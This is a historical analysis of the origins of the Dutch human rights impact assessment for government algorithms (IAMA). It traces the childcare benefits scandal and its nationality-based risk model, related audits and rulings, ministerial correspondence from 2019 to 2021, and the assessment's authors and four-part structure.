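# Origins of the Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)

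## The childcare benefits scandal and other disputed government algorithms

The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) is a questionnaire that helps Dutch public bodies decide, on human rights grounds, whether and how to use an algorithm. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned it from Utrecht University, which published it in 2021. Shortly before publication, the ministry's State Secretary, Knops, wrote in answer to parliamentary questions that the IAMA would help public bodies map risks to human rights, including discrimination, while a system was still in development, and reduce those risks (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*).

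In January 2021, a scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part, brought down the Dutch cabinet. Whether the IAMA was a response to that scandal, as it appears to be, depends on the timing of events and on what the algorithm did.

### The benefit and the debts

Dutch parents who work or study can get back part of what they pay a registered childcare provider. The scheme dates from 2005, and the benefits department of the tax authority runs it. A low-income household can recover up to 96 per cent of its costs and a high-income household 33.3 per cent, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The department pays in advance and works out the final entitlement afterwards. Politicians chose that order when they designed the system, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's July 2020 investigation report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen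 De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The department has to pay within eight weeks, before anyone has been able to check the application, and it reclaims any excess much later.

So mistakes came to light late, when parents were told to repay money. The way the tax authority recovered these debts made them ruinous. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or a parent had paid their own contribution late or in part, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments. A family that had underpaid its share could owe tens of thousands of euros. Poorer families often owed the most because they had received the most.

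If the department had labelled a parent a fraudster, and that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, it automatically added the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. Having several children in day care was enough to reach the €10,000 threshold. Parents with this label lost the usual option of repaying in instalments. Amnesty International found that the tax authority used the €3,000 threshold only to get through thousands of requests for payment schemes more quickly. Families lost jobs and homes, and some marriages broke up.

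The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2024), the junior finance minister, reported on 4 October 2024 that the government had recognised 37,700 parents as victims of the scandal, out of more than 69,000 who had come forward. This is the best official count to quote, but assessments continued until the end of 2025, so the final number may be higher. Recognised parents received at least €30,000 and on average €40,400, according to a letter of 12 February 2026 in the records of the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

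The count is now disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (relayed in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The ministry will not ask for the money back. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026) conceded in July that Parliament was right to ask questions about possible overcompensation. The official figure covers only the parents whom the state accepted as victims, not their children, and the number of parents the state actually wronged may be much smaller.

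### The risk classification model

From 2013, the benefits department used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should look at. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reconstructed how it worked from interviews, correspondence and eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

The department trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard, a list of several dozen indicators with a value for each possible answer. One indicator was the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the model checked all applications against the scorecard and combined the values into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each application. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score.

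Case handlers then worked from the top of the ranking. One employee told the Authority that the 100 highest scores went to handlers each time. The department wrote that handlers in principle checked everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that. Applications with a low score went through automatically. A handler who opened a selected file could not see which indicators had raised the score.

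A high score could delay the draft decision, and therefore payment of the advance, and usually led to a letter asking for evidence, but it did not in itself create a debt. Amnesty International goes further, saying that benefits were suspended immediately and that parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. The handler could then label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. The department's director said the model was meant to catch mistakes at the advance stage, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

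One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The scorecard of May 2018 assigned the value 8 to one answer (and to a missing or unknown nationality) and −1 to the other. The director confirmed that not being Dutch counted as a higher risk, but said that it could never produce a high score on its own. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. The tax authority said that it had used the indicator since 2013, but the surviving records show it only from March 2016. The tax authority removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

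Nationality had some relevance to the benefit, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model contained no indicator for lawful residence. The Authority found the use of nationality unlawful, because less intrusive processing would have sufficed, and discriminatory, because the distinction was disproportionate to its aim. The government later argued, in an August 2021 reply to Amnesty, that taking citizenship into account did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this argument, which seems unconvincing because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship still sorts people by nationality, even if coarsely.

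### Strict law, recovery and manual fraud hunts

The debts were so large because of the all-or-nothing recovery, not because of how parents were selected. Parents selected by the model lost tens of thousands of euros, and those whom officials picked out in other ways lost just as much. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. It also describes a financial incentive that had little to do with software. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which rewarded officials for recovering as much as possible.

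Much of the selection was manual. In 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for organised fraud. This was the period of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The team mostly targeted childcare agencies. After a tip from, for instance, the police or a municipal health service, it queried the tax authority's databases for everyone connected with the tip. The queries covered nationality and any second nationality, and staff tabulated the results in an internal memo called the "quick scan". In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

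The team occasionally requested risk scores from the model to fill out a file but, according to the tax authority, never used them to select cases. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged the use of nationality in these investigations discriminatory as well, so the discrimination in the scandal had at least two sources, only one of which was an algorithm. The tax authority also kept a separate fraud blacklist, first developed in 2001. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that nationality and appearance counted as risk factors for that list.

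An assessment like the IAMA, done before the model's launch, could have caught the nationality indicator, and perhaps the fact that handlers did not know why the model had selected a case. It would not have changed the recovery policy unless the assessors had also asked what happened to people after the algorithm selected them.

### How the facts came out

Some years before the scandal, in 2016 and 2017, four public advisory and oversight bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. On 9 August 2017 the National Ombudsman published an investigation of 232 families and concluded that the benefits department had been disproportionately harsh to them.

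In April 2017 the Data Protection Authority received a tip that the department was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. The tax authority replied in July that it held no such data and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that this reply had been partly wrong and partly incomplete.

According to Amnesty, the affair became widely known in 2018. The press and the House of Representatives gave it much attention in 2019, and on 14 November 2019 a government advisory committee published its interim report, *Omzien in verwondering* ("Looking back in astonishment"). The final part followed on 12 March 2020. The committee concluded that the department had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and overstepped them. Also in March 2020, the tax authority stopped using its blacklist, when the list's existence became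 public.

The Ombudsman and the committee had mainly condemned harsh enforcement, while the Data Protection Authority's report of 16 July 2020 emphasized the algorithm. The government's internal auditors had already established that the model used nationality, and the Authority now found this unlawful. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020) wrote to Parliament about the report the next day. Associated Press' *Dutch watchdog* (2020) reported to foreign readers that the tax office had targeted citizens for holding double nationality, which describes the fraud team's searches better than the model. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), dated 25 November 2021, the Authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million.

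Also in July 2020, the House appointed a committee of inquiry. The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December 2020, and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

### SyRI, the Court of Audit and Rotterdam

On 5 February 2020, five months before the Data Protection Authority's report, a Dutch court had ruled against another government algorithm, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). Bodies such as the tax authority and the employee insurance agency UWV used SyRI to combine large amounts of data and detect fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI infringed too far on citizens' privacy.

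The legal ground of the ruling was privacy, but the court's concerns were broader. Knops summarised its reasons in his answer to Bouchallikh and colleagues. The court did not object in principle to using algorithms and profiles to fight fraud, but it found the intrusion disproportionate and the system too opaque. Outsiders could not tell which facts raised a person's risk, what kind of model calculated that risk or how the model had been validated. It was unclear how people would learn that their data were in the system, or how they could check them. No independent party oversaw the combining of data as a whole, and the court could not establish that the state had dealt with the risk of discrimination.

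The Netherlands Court of Audit published a broader survey, *Aandacht voor algoritmes* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021), on 26 January 2021, eleven days after the cabinet resigned. The timing was coincidental, as the Court had begun the work early in 2020. It asked every ministry which predictive and prescriptive algorithms it used in decisions that mattered to citizens or businesses. Most of the algorithms were simple, at most a tenth were advanced, and those that made decisions automatically handled only routine administration. These findings were fairly reassuring, but they relied on the ministries' own reports, and almost all the ministries admitted that they had no good central overview of the algorithms they were using.

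The auditors reported finding no fully self-learning algorithms, only "learning" ones, with a human always involved in the learning. But the Data Protection Authority and Amnesty both call the benefits model self-learning. The difference is partly one of terminology. The benefits model learned from examples each time it was trained and then applied the resulting scorecard, and whether that counts as self-learning depends on how much weight one gives the trainers' role. The Court of Audit also complained that officials had no shared vocabulary for such things.

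The more consequential finding of the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) was that, despite all the public attention, there were still no concrete instruments for testing an algorithm. Ministries relied on general rules for privacy and information security, and their staff were asking for something made for algorithms. The Court therefore wrote its own assessment framework, covering governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls, with ethics considered in all four, and tried it out on three algorithms. The agency using one of these deliberately hid the reasons for a warning from its staff so that they would investigate for themselves instead of following the computer. That is a respectable argument for not showing staff the reasons, which looked so damaging in the benefits department, but it helps only if they investigate with an open mind. The Court recommended that the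 cabinet, through the interior minister, have the framework turned into quality requirements that developers could apply from the start.

In April 2021, the Rotterdam audit office identified a subtler problem in its report *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"). The city used a model trained on past investigations to estimate the chance that something was wrong with a person's welfare payments. It invited people with a high estimate to an interview and then reviewed their entitlement. The model did not use nationality, but it did use skill in spoken language, which the auditors pointed out can stand in for descent or ethnicity. Through such a proxy variable, people who share a protected characteristic can be checked more often even though the model never receives that characteristic.

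The city replied that the model estimated risk and did not detect fraud, that it used pseudonymised data, and that staff screened the output to prevent needless reviews. An internal audit requested by the city had concluded that the developers had thought carefully about bias. Knops nevertheless agreed with the auditors that indirect variables could produce bias, and added that they are harder to recognise than direct ones. He declined to have the project stopped because, he said, municipalities are themselves responsible for obeying the law.

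### What a data protection impact assessment covers

Public bodies already had to carry out one assessment. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. In the DPIA, the organisation describes the processing and its purpose, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, estimates the risks to the people concerned and sets out measures to address them. The benefits model had been running for five years when this duty took effect.

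Formally, a DPIA does not exclude rights other than privacy, as the GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. When the Rotterdam auditors argued that the regulation was not enough to secure the ethics and quality of algorithms, Knops answered that the tests it requires in advance also serve to protect other fundamental freedoms. The benefits case gave this view some support, because the Data Protection Authority had used privacy law there to condemn discrimination.

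In practice, the scope of a DPIA narrows from the start, because an organisation carries one out when it processes personal data. Its questions therefore tend to be about the data, such as which items it collects, on what legal basis, and who can see them. There is no obvious place to ask whether a parent can find out what they did wrong, or whether the penalty fits the mistake. The people who usually carry out the assessment are also unlikely to raise these questions. Algemene Rekenkamer found that privacy experts and programmers generally took part in developing an algorithm, while lawyers and policy advisers often did not. It also found that DPIAs were too hard for lay people to obtain and understand, so the people affected could hardly make up for the gaps.

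The Court's three test cases met nearly all of its privacy requirements, but across the study the Court often found no measures against bias. Rotterdam followed the same pattern. The city had taken sensible steps to protect data by leaving out nationality and pseudonymising the files, but it still used language skill as an input.

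## How the Ministry of the Interior came to commission the assessment

Most of the evidence for how the IAMA began is in letters that ministers sent to the House of Representatives between March 2019 and June 2021. The earliest is about a legal study that the ministry had also commissioned from Utrecht University.

### A study of rights other than privacy

Vetzo, Gerards and Nehmelman published *Algoritmes en grondrechten* ("Algorithms and fundamental rights") in 2018. Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister, explained why the ministry had wanted the study in a letter of 28 March to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2019). Official committees and research institutes had been writing about technology and fundamental rights since 2000, but mostly about privacy and data protection, and the two oldest committees had mainly asked whether the constitution needed changing. Nobody had systematically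 studied what new technologies meant for other rights under Dutch law. The ministry asked the researchers to help fill that gap with a "quick scan".

They examined big data, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with an internet connection) and AI, which all depend on algorithms, and their effects on four clusters of rights: privacy, equality, freedom rights such as free expression, and procedural rights. Procedural rights cover people's ability to contest a decision. To appeal, for instance, a citizen has to be able to find out how a public body reached its decision.

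The researchers were reluctant to rank the problems because the clusters overlap and the technology keeps changing. They did single out algorithmic bias as a threat to equal treatment and opacity as a threat to procedural rights. In 2018 the benefits department was running a model that was both biased and opaque.

Ollongren accepted the diagnosis and looked largely to data protection law for a remedy. She wrote that a privacy impact assessment (the DPIA) could help prevent discrimination. She also announced a toolbox on responsible innovation for public bodies and a policy paper on AI and public values. So in early 2019 the ministry already wanted officials to think about rights other than privacy, but it expected to rely heavily on a privacy instrument to protect those rights.

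The IAMA plausibly grew out of the study. The same ministry commissioned both from the same university, and Gerards was an author of both, according to Data School's web page *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, which uses the IAMA's English name. This is good evidence of continuity in people and ideas, but it doesn't show that anyone at the ministry had an assessment in mind in 2018.

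### The policy letter of October 2019

Ollongren sent the promised policy paper to the Tweede Kamer (2019) on 8 October 2019, together with the government's AI strategy and a letter on legal safeguards for data analysis by public bodies. She wrote that the paper built on her response to the Utrecht study. The paper covered six values rooted in human rights: non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and the right to a fair trial. For each, she described what AI might improve or damage and what the government was already doing.

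The letter does not mention a human rights impact assessment. Its closest proposal was to turn the vague idea of "human-centred AI" into principles that developers could apply, starting with non-discrimination. Ollongren also planned a platform where public bodies could share knowledge, more diplomacy on the subject, and research into whether the existing supervisory bodies were equipped to oversee algorithms. She thought it was too early to judge whether standards, audits and other control mechanisms were effective or even desirable, let alone to make them compulsory.

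She did not mention childcare benefits either. Her examples of discrimination by algorithm came from recruitment and credit scoring.

### Amnesty's proposal and the minister's first answer

A House committee was due to debate this letter on 4 December. Six days earlier its members received Amnesty International's *Reactie Amnesty Brief regering AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019). Amnesty welcomed the minister's intentions but called her measures insufficient. It said she had looked for discrimination in the data, the algorithm and its error margins, but not in the decisions to buy and use a system or in how it was audited. Amnesty also cited a report by the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, who had found that governments used AI disproportionately often for decisions about poor people.

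Amnesty proposed a binding human rights test that organisations would carry out before procuring, designing, developing or using an AI system, and again while using it. The test was meant to identify, prevent and address possible violations, including those of social and economic rights. Amnesty wanted to hold companies to account as well as public institutions. It had published a report on Facebook and Google, *Surveillance Giants*, the week before, and it used the two companies as its main example without mentioning the childcare benefits scandal.

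In the debate, Özütok, an MP for the green-left party GroenLinks, put the proposal to the minister in almost the same words as Amnesty. The minister was now Knops, who later answered the questions about Rotterdam as State Secretary. He had not seen Amnesty's letter, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2020). He replied that the GDPR already provided for a privacy impact assessment, which organisations must always carry out when an AI application uses personal data, and that the Data Protection Authority had announced stricter checks on the results. In his view, this meant that the role was in effect already filled.

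This overstated the duty, which applies only to high-risk processing. It also did not address most of Amnesty's request for a test that covered all human rights and started before the purchase. Knops promised a written reply on both subjects when Özütok pressed him on the UN report.

Knops's answer helps date the IAMA. If his officials had already been preparing a human rights assessment, the obvious reply to Özütok would have been to mention it, but he did not. Either there was no such plan on 4 December 2019, or it was too tentative to include in his briefing.

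The debate took place three weeks after the advisory committee's interim report, when the benefits scandal was in the news. Knops said that the Court of Audit would soon start research on benefits, and that everyone knew, also from current events, how important it was to check whether government systems worked in practice as intended. He was probably thinking of the scandal, but he was answering a question about data analysis at the Court, and he did not return to the subject when he answered Özütok.

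### What changed by March 2020

The written reply reached the Tweede Kamer on 13 March 2020, a hundred days after the debate (Tweede Kamer, 2020). Knops signed it with Dekker, the minister for legal protection. They no longer argued that the DPIA was enough. Responding to Amnesty's proposal, they wrote that the interior ministry was exploring (*verkent*) the development of a human rights impact assessment for public bodies, so that these bodies could identify and address possible effects on human rights early. Later in the reply, when discussing the UN report, they wrote that the ministry was developing (*ontwikkelt*) such an assessment to map and reduce risks, including discrimination.

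The two verbs do not quite agree, perhaps because different officials drafted the two passages. The safer, weaker reading is that the ministry had started work but had not decided what to produce. Neither verb is evidence that it had hired anyone.

The ministers' version was also much more modest than Amnesty's original idea. They said nothing about making the assessment binding, and they had designed it only for public bodies. They wrote that the government could later look at whether companies might use it too, and encourage them to do so.

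Amnesty is only one possible cause of the change in the ministry's position over the winter. On 20 December 2019, between the debate and the reply, the government sent the Tweede Kamer (2019) the study of supervision that Ollongren had announced in October. The researchers advised against requiring public bodies to report their most far-reaching algorithms to a central authority. They argued that it is hard to say which algorithms are far-reaching, because that depends partly on what officials do with the results. They also thought the requirement would create false certainty, because reporting an algorithm would not show whether it complied with the rules. They recommended that the government develop and introduce an algorithm impact assessment instead.

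This is closer than Amnesty's proposal to what the ministry went on to do in form and intended users, though not in substance, since Amnesty made human rights the test. The SyRI ruling followed in February 2020, and Knops and Dekker referred to it in their reply, but only to stress the importance of transparency. They never said which of these had persuaded the ministry. My guess is a combination, but an outsider can judge only from the order of events.

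### A promise for early 2021

On 20 November 2020, four members of the government sent the Tweede Kamer their response to three studies of algorithms (Tweede Kamer, 2020). One study covered the law on algorithms that make decisions, another the unforeseen effects of self-learning algorithms, and the third whether court procedure was keeping up with big data. All three stemmed from earlier promises or motions on other subjects, such as the collection of traffic fines and the algorithms of private companies.

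The government concluded that existing law already applied to algorithms. It considered the general rules on discrimination, data protection and legal protection broadly fit for the future, but legislators had often worded them so openly that organisations could not be sure what they meant in a particular case. Responsible use therefore required policy as well as law. As part of that policy, the government promised to deliver a model for an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2021, to help public bodies address the risks that algorithms pose to human rights at an early stage. This was the first delivery date given for the assessment in these letters.

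In another parliamentary paper, the government told the Tweede Kamer that the impact assessment would also cover the risks of profiling, and that the ministry had given Tilburg University the job of writing the non-discrimination principles. The government expected the principles by the end of "this year" and the assessment early in the next, so the paper must date from 2020.

The House showed little interest in the assessment at this stage. A committee asked the minister for legal protection 18 questions about the November response, and he did not mention the human rights assessment in his answers of 14 December (Tweede Kamer, 2020). He wrote that an impact assessment was a better way to avoid unforeseen effects than restricting self-learning algorithms, but his example was the existing duty to assess risky processing of personal data. The principles had by then been delayed until January.

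### The letters of June 2021

The assessment did not appear in the first quarter of 2021. On 3 June Knops, again State Secretary, told the Tweede Kamer (2021) that the ministry would publish it "soon". By then it was called the IAMA. On 10 June he, Ollongren, Dekker and the State Secretary for economic affairs sent the Tweede Kamer (2021) a progress report on algorithm policy. They wrote that Utrecht University was developing the IAMA on the government's behalf and that they expected it at the end of June.

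They presented it as one of three instruments:

- The *Handreiking AI-systeemprincipes voor non-discriminatie* is the guide to non-discrimination that Ollongren had announced in October 2019. It translates the main legal rules into design principles, so that developers can find and remove discriminatory patterns while they are still building a system. It was ready in January 2021.
- The *Code Goed Digitaal Openbaar Bestuur* is a code for good digital government, which the House had asked for in September 2019. It arranges principles and values under democracy, the rule of law and administrative capacity, and suggests what an organisation should do to uphold them.
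- The IAMA was the third.

None of the three instruments was binding. The ministers called them aids for public bodies that want to use algorithms. In a table of existing rules and instruments, they put the IAMA directly above the compulsory DPIA. Over the following year, the government would test the instruments with ministries, agencies and local authorities and work out how they fitted together. It looked to the EU for binding rules. The European Commission had proposed a regulation on AI in April, and the government intended to follow it as far as the proposed safeguards were sufficient.

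In March and November 2020 ministers had written about catching risks "at an early stage", but the IAMA was now described as covering the whole life cycle of an algorithm. This brought it closer to Amnesty's proposal, which also included testing during use. The other half of that proposal, the obligation, was still missing.

In their letters of March 2020, November 2020 and June 2021, the ministers did not say when they had signed a contract with Utrecht University or what the work cost. The promise of November 2020 suggests that the work was under way by then, but it does not show that a contract had been signed. It is also not entirely clear who did the work. The ministers mentioned only the university. Data School lists four authors, all current or former employees of the university, and names the ministry as the client. But the consultancy Dialogic wrote in *Development Impact Assessment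 Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) that it had developed the IAMA together with the university.

### Did the scandal produce the IAMA?

In June 2021, the IAMA looked like the government's response to the childcare benefits scandal. The cabinet had resigned over the scandal five months earlier, and the ministers used the second paragraph of their 10 June letter to discuss motions that MPs had tabled after the parliamentary inquiry.

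The ministry was working on a human rights assessment, or at least exploring one, by 13 March 2020. The House did not appoint its committee of inquiry until that July, and the government had promised the assessment for early 2021 before the committee reported. The inquiry's findings, the motions and the fall of the cabinet therefore cannot have given the ministry the idea, but they may still have affected the IAMA's content, since it was unfinished in June 2021.

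The childcare benefits scandal itself could still have been a cause, because it was public knowledge well before March 2020 and the officials who began exploring an assessment that winter almost certainly knew about it. I doubt it was the main cause, because people were then still mostly angry about harsh enforcement, and a questionnaire about algorithms would be an odd remedy for that. The Data Protection Authority's report on the algorithm came four months after the ministers' reply to Özütok. Ministers also did not mention childcare benefits in their letters of October 2019, March 2020 and November 2020. But this omission is weak evidence, because a government in the middle of a scandal has good reason not to bring it up, and the tax authority was another minister's responsibility.

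In June 2021 the ministers listed the IAMA among the projects that followed from the policy letter of October 2019, which would place its origin in ordinary policy work. I would treat this with some caution, because they were writing a progress report, which gave them a reason to present projects as following from a plan. The October letter also contains no such assessment, although it includes the other two instruments, the principles as a new measure and the code as work in progress. The IAMA could still have come from the letter indirectly, through the study of supervision that Ollongren announced in it and the researchers' advice to introduce an impact assessment. The ministers' list does show that the ministry regarded the IAMA as part of its existing programme on AI and human rights.

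The motions are weaker evidence of why the ministry commissioned the IAMA than their prominent place in the letter suggests, because the ministers did not offer the IAMA as a response to any of the three. Azarkan, a member of the House, had asked for a legal framework for AI, and the ministers described the steps towards additional legislation. In response to another of his motions, they said they would set up a committee to check the government's guidelines on data analysis. A motion by Klaver and others led to a trial of a public register of algorithms.

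Knops had come closer to doing so a week before. Bouchallikh and Bromet had asked what he was doing, in line with Klaver's motion, to keep nationality and ethnicity out of the government's self-learning algorithms. In his answer of 3 June, he cited the instruments he had just described, including the IAMA, as help for public bodies in choosing the right variables. He then turned to a separate, government-wide search for improper uses of nationality, ethnicity and place of birth in risk models. That search did come directly from motions after the inquiry. His answer does connect the scandal to the IAMA, but only in what the government used the IAMA for once the project existed.

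The ministry missed its deadline in the months when the scandal was doing the government the most damage. The schedule therefore shows no sign that the scandal made the project more urgent, though it may have.

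## The authors and the document they wrote

Four people wrote the first version of the IAMA. Janneke Gerards is a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University. Mirko Tobias Schäfer and Iris Muis came from Utrecht Data School, which had spent years helping officials discuss the ethics of their data projects. The affiliation of the fourth author, Arthur Vankan, is less clear, as is the role of the consultancy Dialogic.

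### Four authors and a consultancy

Gerards had published on equal treatment law since at least 2002 and co-authored the ministry's 2018 study. Schäfer co-founded Data School in 2013. Muis described its beginnings in the Centre for Digital Humanities interview *Data School as ethical guide for the digital government* (2022). Media students wanted to research what happened on online platforms, but their department could not afford the teaching time, so the founders looked for outside partners with money and their own questions. Each project had to give the partner something it could use immediately, such as a guide or a workshop. Muis took a law degree and then a master's in conflict studies and human rights, and joined Data School in about 2015.

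In her interview, Muis introduced Vankan as a "digital technology consultant" and Gerards and Schäfer by their university roles, although Data School counts all four as current or former university employees. Dialogic says it helped develop the first version and makes a similar statement about the second in *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026). *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) lists Vankan as an author of both versions but names only the university as developer. The simplest explanation is that Vankan worked for Dialogic and was its contribution to the project, but none of these sources confirms this, and the first version gives Vankan's affiliation as Utrecht University.

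### DEDA and the ministry's call

Data School's earlier tool, De Ethische Data Assistent (Data Ethics Decision Aid, or DEDA), is a poster covered in questions. A project team lays it on a table and works its way around it, discussing the ethical pitfalls of, say, an algorithm or the use of drones. In Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, Muis compared it to the Game of the Goose, a board game. By then she had given at least 200 workshops and lectures in more than 50 municipalities. Franzke, Muis and Schäfer date the tool's development to 2016–2018 in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)* (2021).

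Data analysts at the City of Utrecht helped make DEDA, according to Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid*. The undated announcement cites software used by Michigan's unemployment agency that wrongly identified people as receiving welfare illegally. Utrecht Data School was therefore probably aware of this danger before the Dutch scandal became widely known in 2018.

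Muis also described how the IAMA began. In 2020 the ministry put out a call for an impact assessment for AI. The four wrote a proposal together, and the ministry selected it. The work went quickly, she said, because Data School already had experience with such an instrument. They then tested a prototype with government organisations for four months.

That remark is the best evidence that DEDA influenced the IAMA, since the IAMA's list of literature does not include DEDA. The two tools work in much the same way. Schäfer, Franzke and Muis (2022), in *Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, tell the group to appoint one person to record the answers and to create an action item for each question it cannot answer immediately. But that edition of the DEDA poster is later than the IAMA, so some of the shared features may have come from the IAMA.

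In both interviews Muis connected the ministry's call with the childcare benefits scandal, and in the earlier one she gave the scandal as the reason for the call. Her account is some evidence, because she answered the call. But she was speaking at least two years later, when the scandal had become the standard example of what could go wrong, and she did not say in which month the call came. The ministry was already exploring an assessment in March 2020. If it issued the call after July, when the Data Protection Authority published its report on the benefits model, the scandal could easily have shaped the assignment without prompting the original idea.

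### One tool linked to the others

The first version is available in English as the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (March 2022). It has 99 pages and 57 questions. The authors call it a discussion and decision-making tool. They intended it for any public body considering developing, buying, adjusting or using an algorithm, though a team can also use it to reflect on one already in use. The commissioning client (whoever in the organisation ordered the algorithm) is primarily responsible for making sure the assessment takes place.

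The IAMA specifies who should discuss each question or group of questions. It lists 16 roles, including data scientist, communications specialist and citizen panel. Only the project leader, the legal adviser and the domain expert (an employee who knows the policy area) take part in all four parts. The team records its answers and the main considerations and choices so that the organisation can later account for its decision. The authors print a warning in red where an answer may reveal a serious problem.

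Much of the text consists of links to other frameworks. In Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*, Muis explained that the IAMA brings together the existing Dutch frameworks and a team goes through them one by one. She said no such overview had existed before. The authors link to the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the government's rules on information security and the two other instruments that ministers presented in June 2021. They also say they consulted the Court of Audit's assessment framework as fully as possible. The Court published that framework in January 2021, which was too late to influence the commission, but evidently early enough for the authors to draw on it.

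A team can copy answers between the IAMA and a DPIA, but the authors maintain that a DPIA cannot replace the IAMA. A DPIA is not always required, and it mainly covers the processing of personal data, whereas a decision to use an algorithm can involve much more. Knops had told the House more or less the opposite in December 2019.

### Why, what and how

Schäfer told Utrecht University that most impact assessments cover the model, for instance whether it is biased or its data are accurate, and leave out the context. The IAMA therefore starts before a model exists.

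In Part 1 ("Why?") the team describes the problem and explains why it needs an algorithm when other tools might work. It states its objectives as concretely as it can and ranks them. The authors consider "protection of national security" too vague on its own and want answers such as reducing staff by four full-time posts through automated text analysis. The team then names the public values that support using the algorithm and those it may harm.

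Part 1 also bars an organisation from going ahead in two cases. If the algorithm is likely to affect fundamental rights, the organisation cannot use it without a legal basis that explicitly and clearly allows its use. It also cannot go ahead if it cannot settle who is responsible for what. The authors recommend an exit strategy as well, because an organisation deep into a project may feel that it cannot turn back.

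Part 2 ("What?") covers the data and then the algorithm. The team examines where the data come from, how good they are, what biases they contain and how secure they are. The authors describe a neural network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background of the pictures, which was usually grass for the huskies and snow for the wolves. On the algorithm, the team explains which type it has chosen, how often it is wrong, what assumptions lie behind the choice and weighting of indicators, and to whom it must be explainable. High overall accuracy can mislead, because a test for a fatal disease can be right 99 per cent of the time and still do harm if its errors are sick people whom it declares healthy.

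The authors open Part 3 ("How?") by stating that an algorithm has no undesired effects in itself, and that these always come from its use, its context or the decisions attached to its output. This is too strong, because a scorecard can be biased before anyone uses it, but it gives the team a reason to look beyond the software. The team describes which decisions follow from the output, what role people play in them and whether there are enough qualified staff. It also describes the effects on citizens, including any risk of stigma or discrimination, and how it will preserve the "human measure", a Dutch expression for leaving room for individual circumstances. The remaining questions concern legal protection, communication and auditing.

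### The fundamental rights roadmap

Part 4 is a legal test in seven steps. The team goes through them for each right that the algorithm may affect.

1. Identify the right. An annex lists rights in four clusters: rights relating to the person (including privacy and social and economic rights), freedom rights, equality rights and procedural rights. For every algorithm, the team must at least consider equal treatment, data protection and people's procedural rights, including good administration.
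2. Look for specific legislation. Where a law regulates the right exhaustively, as the GDPR does for data protection, the team applies that law and can skip the remaining steps. Equal treatment law distinguishes two cases. Direct discrimination, on a protected ground such as race, is lawful only under the exceptions listed in the legislation. Indirect discrimination, through a neutral feature such as language that puts a protected group at a disadvantage, calls for a broader justification along the lines of steps 3 to 7.
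3. Grade the seriousness of the interference as red, yellow or green. This depends on how close the algorithm comes to the core of the right. The authors illustrate it with freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, where a full lockdown enforced by fines is red and a duty to give notice of an event is green. They concede that no grade is objectively correct and ask the team to explain its choice.
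4. State the objectives, which the team can copy from Part 1.
5. Judge suitability. The team makes a realistic forecast of whether the algorithm will achieve the objectives. A red grade demands much more rigorous evidence than a green one, and many expected false positives or negatives may be reason enough to abandon the plan.
6. Judge necessity and subsidiarity, that is, whether another tool or an extra safeguard would serve the purpose with less harm to the right. A second annex lists safeguards, from bias correction to a moratorium. If the team chooses one, it goes through the roadmap again. If the grade is red or yellow and doubts remain, the authors see "very good reason" to consider not using the algorithm.
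7. Weigh proportionality. Even a suitable and necessary algorithm may do more harm to a right than its objectives can justify. There are no hard criteria, but the more serious the interference, the weightier the objectives must be.

In Part 1, the authors write that it is desirable for citizens to contribute ideas during the fundamental rights check, where possible and relevant. However, the list of participants for the check includes only the project leader, the domain expert and the legal adviser.

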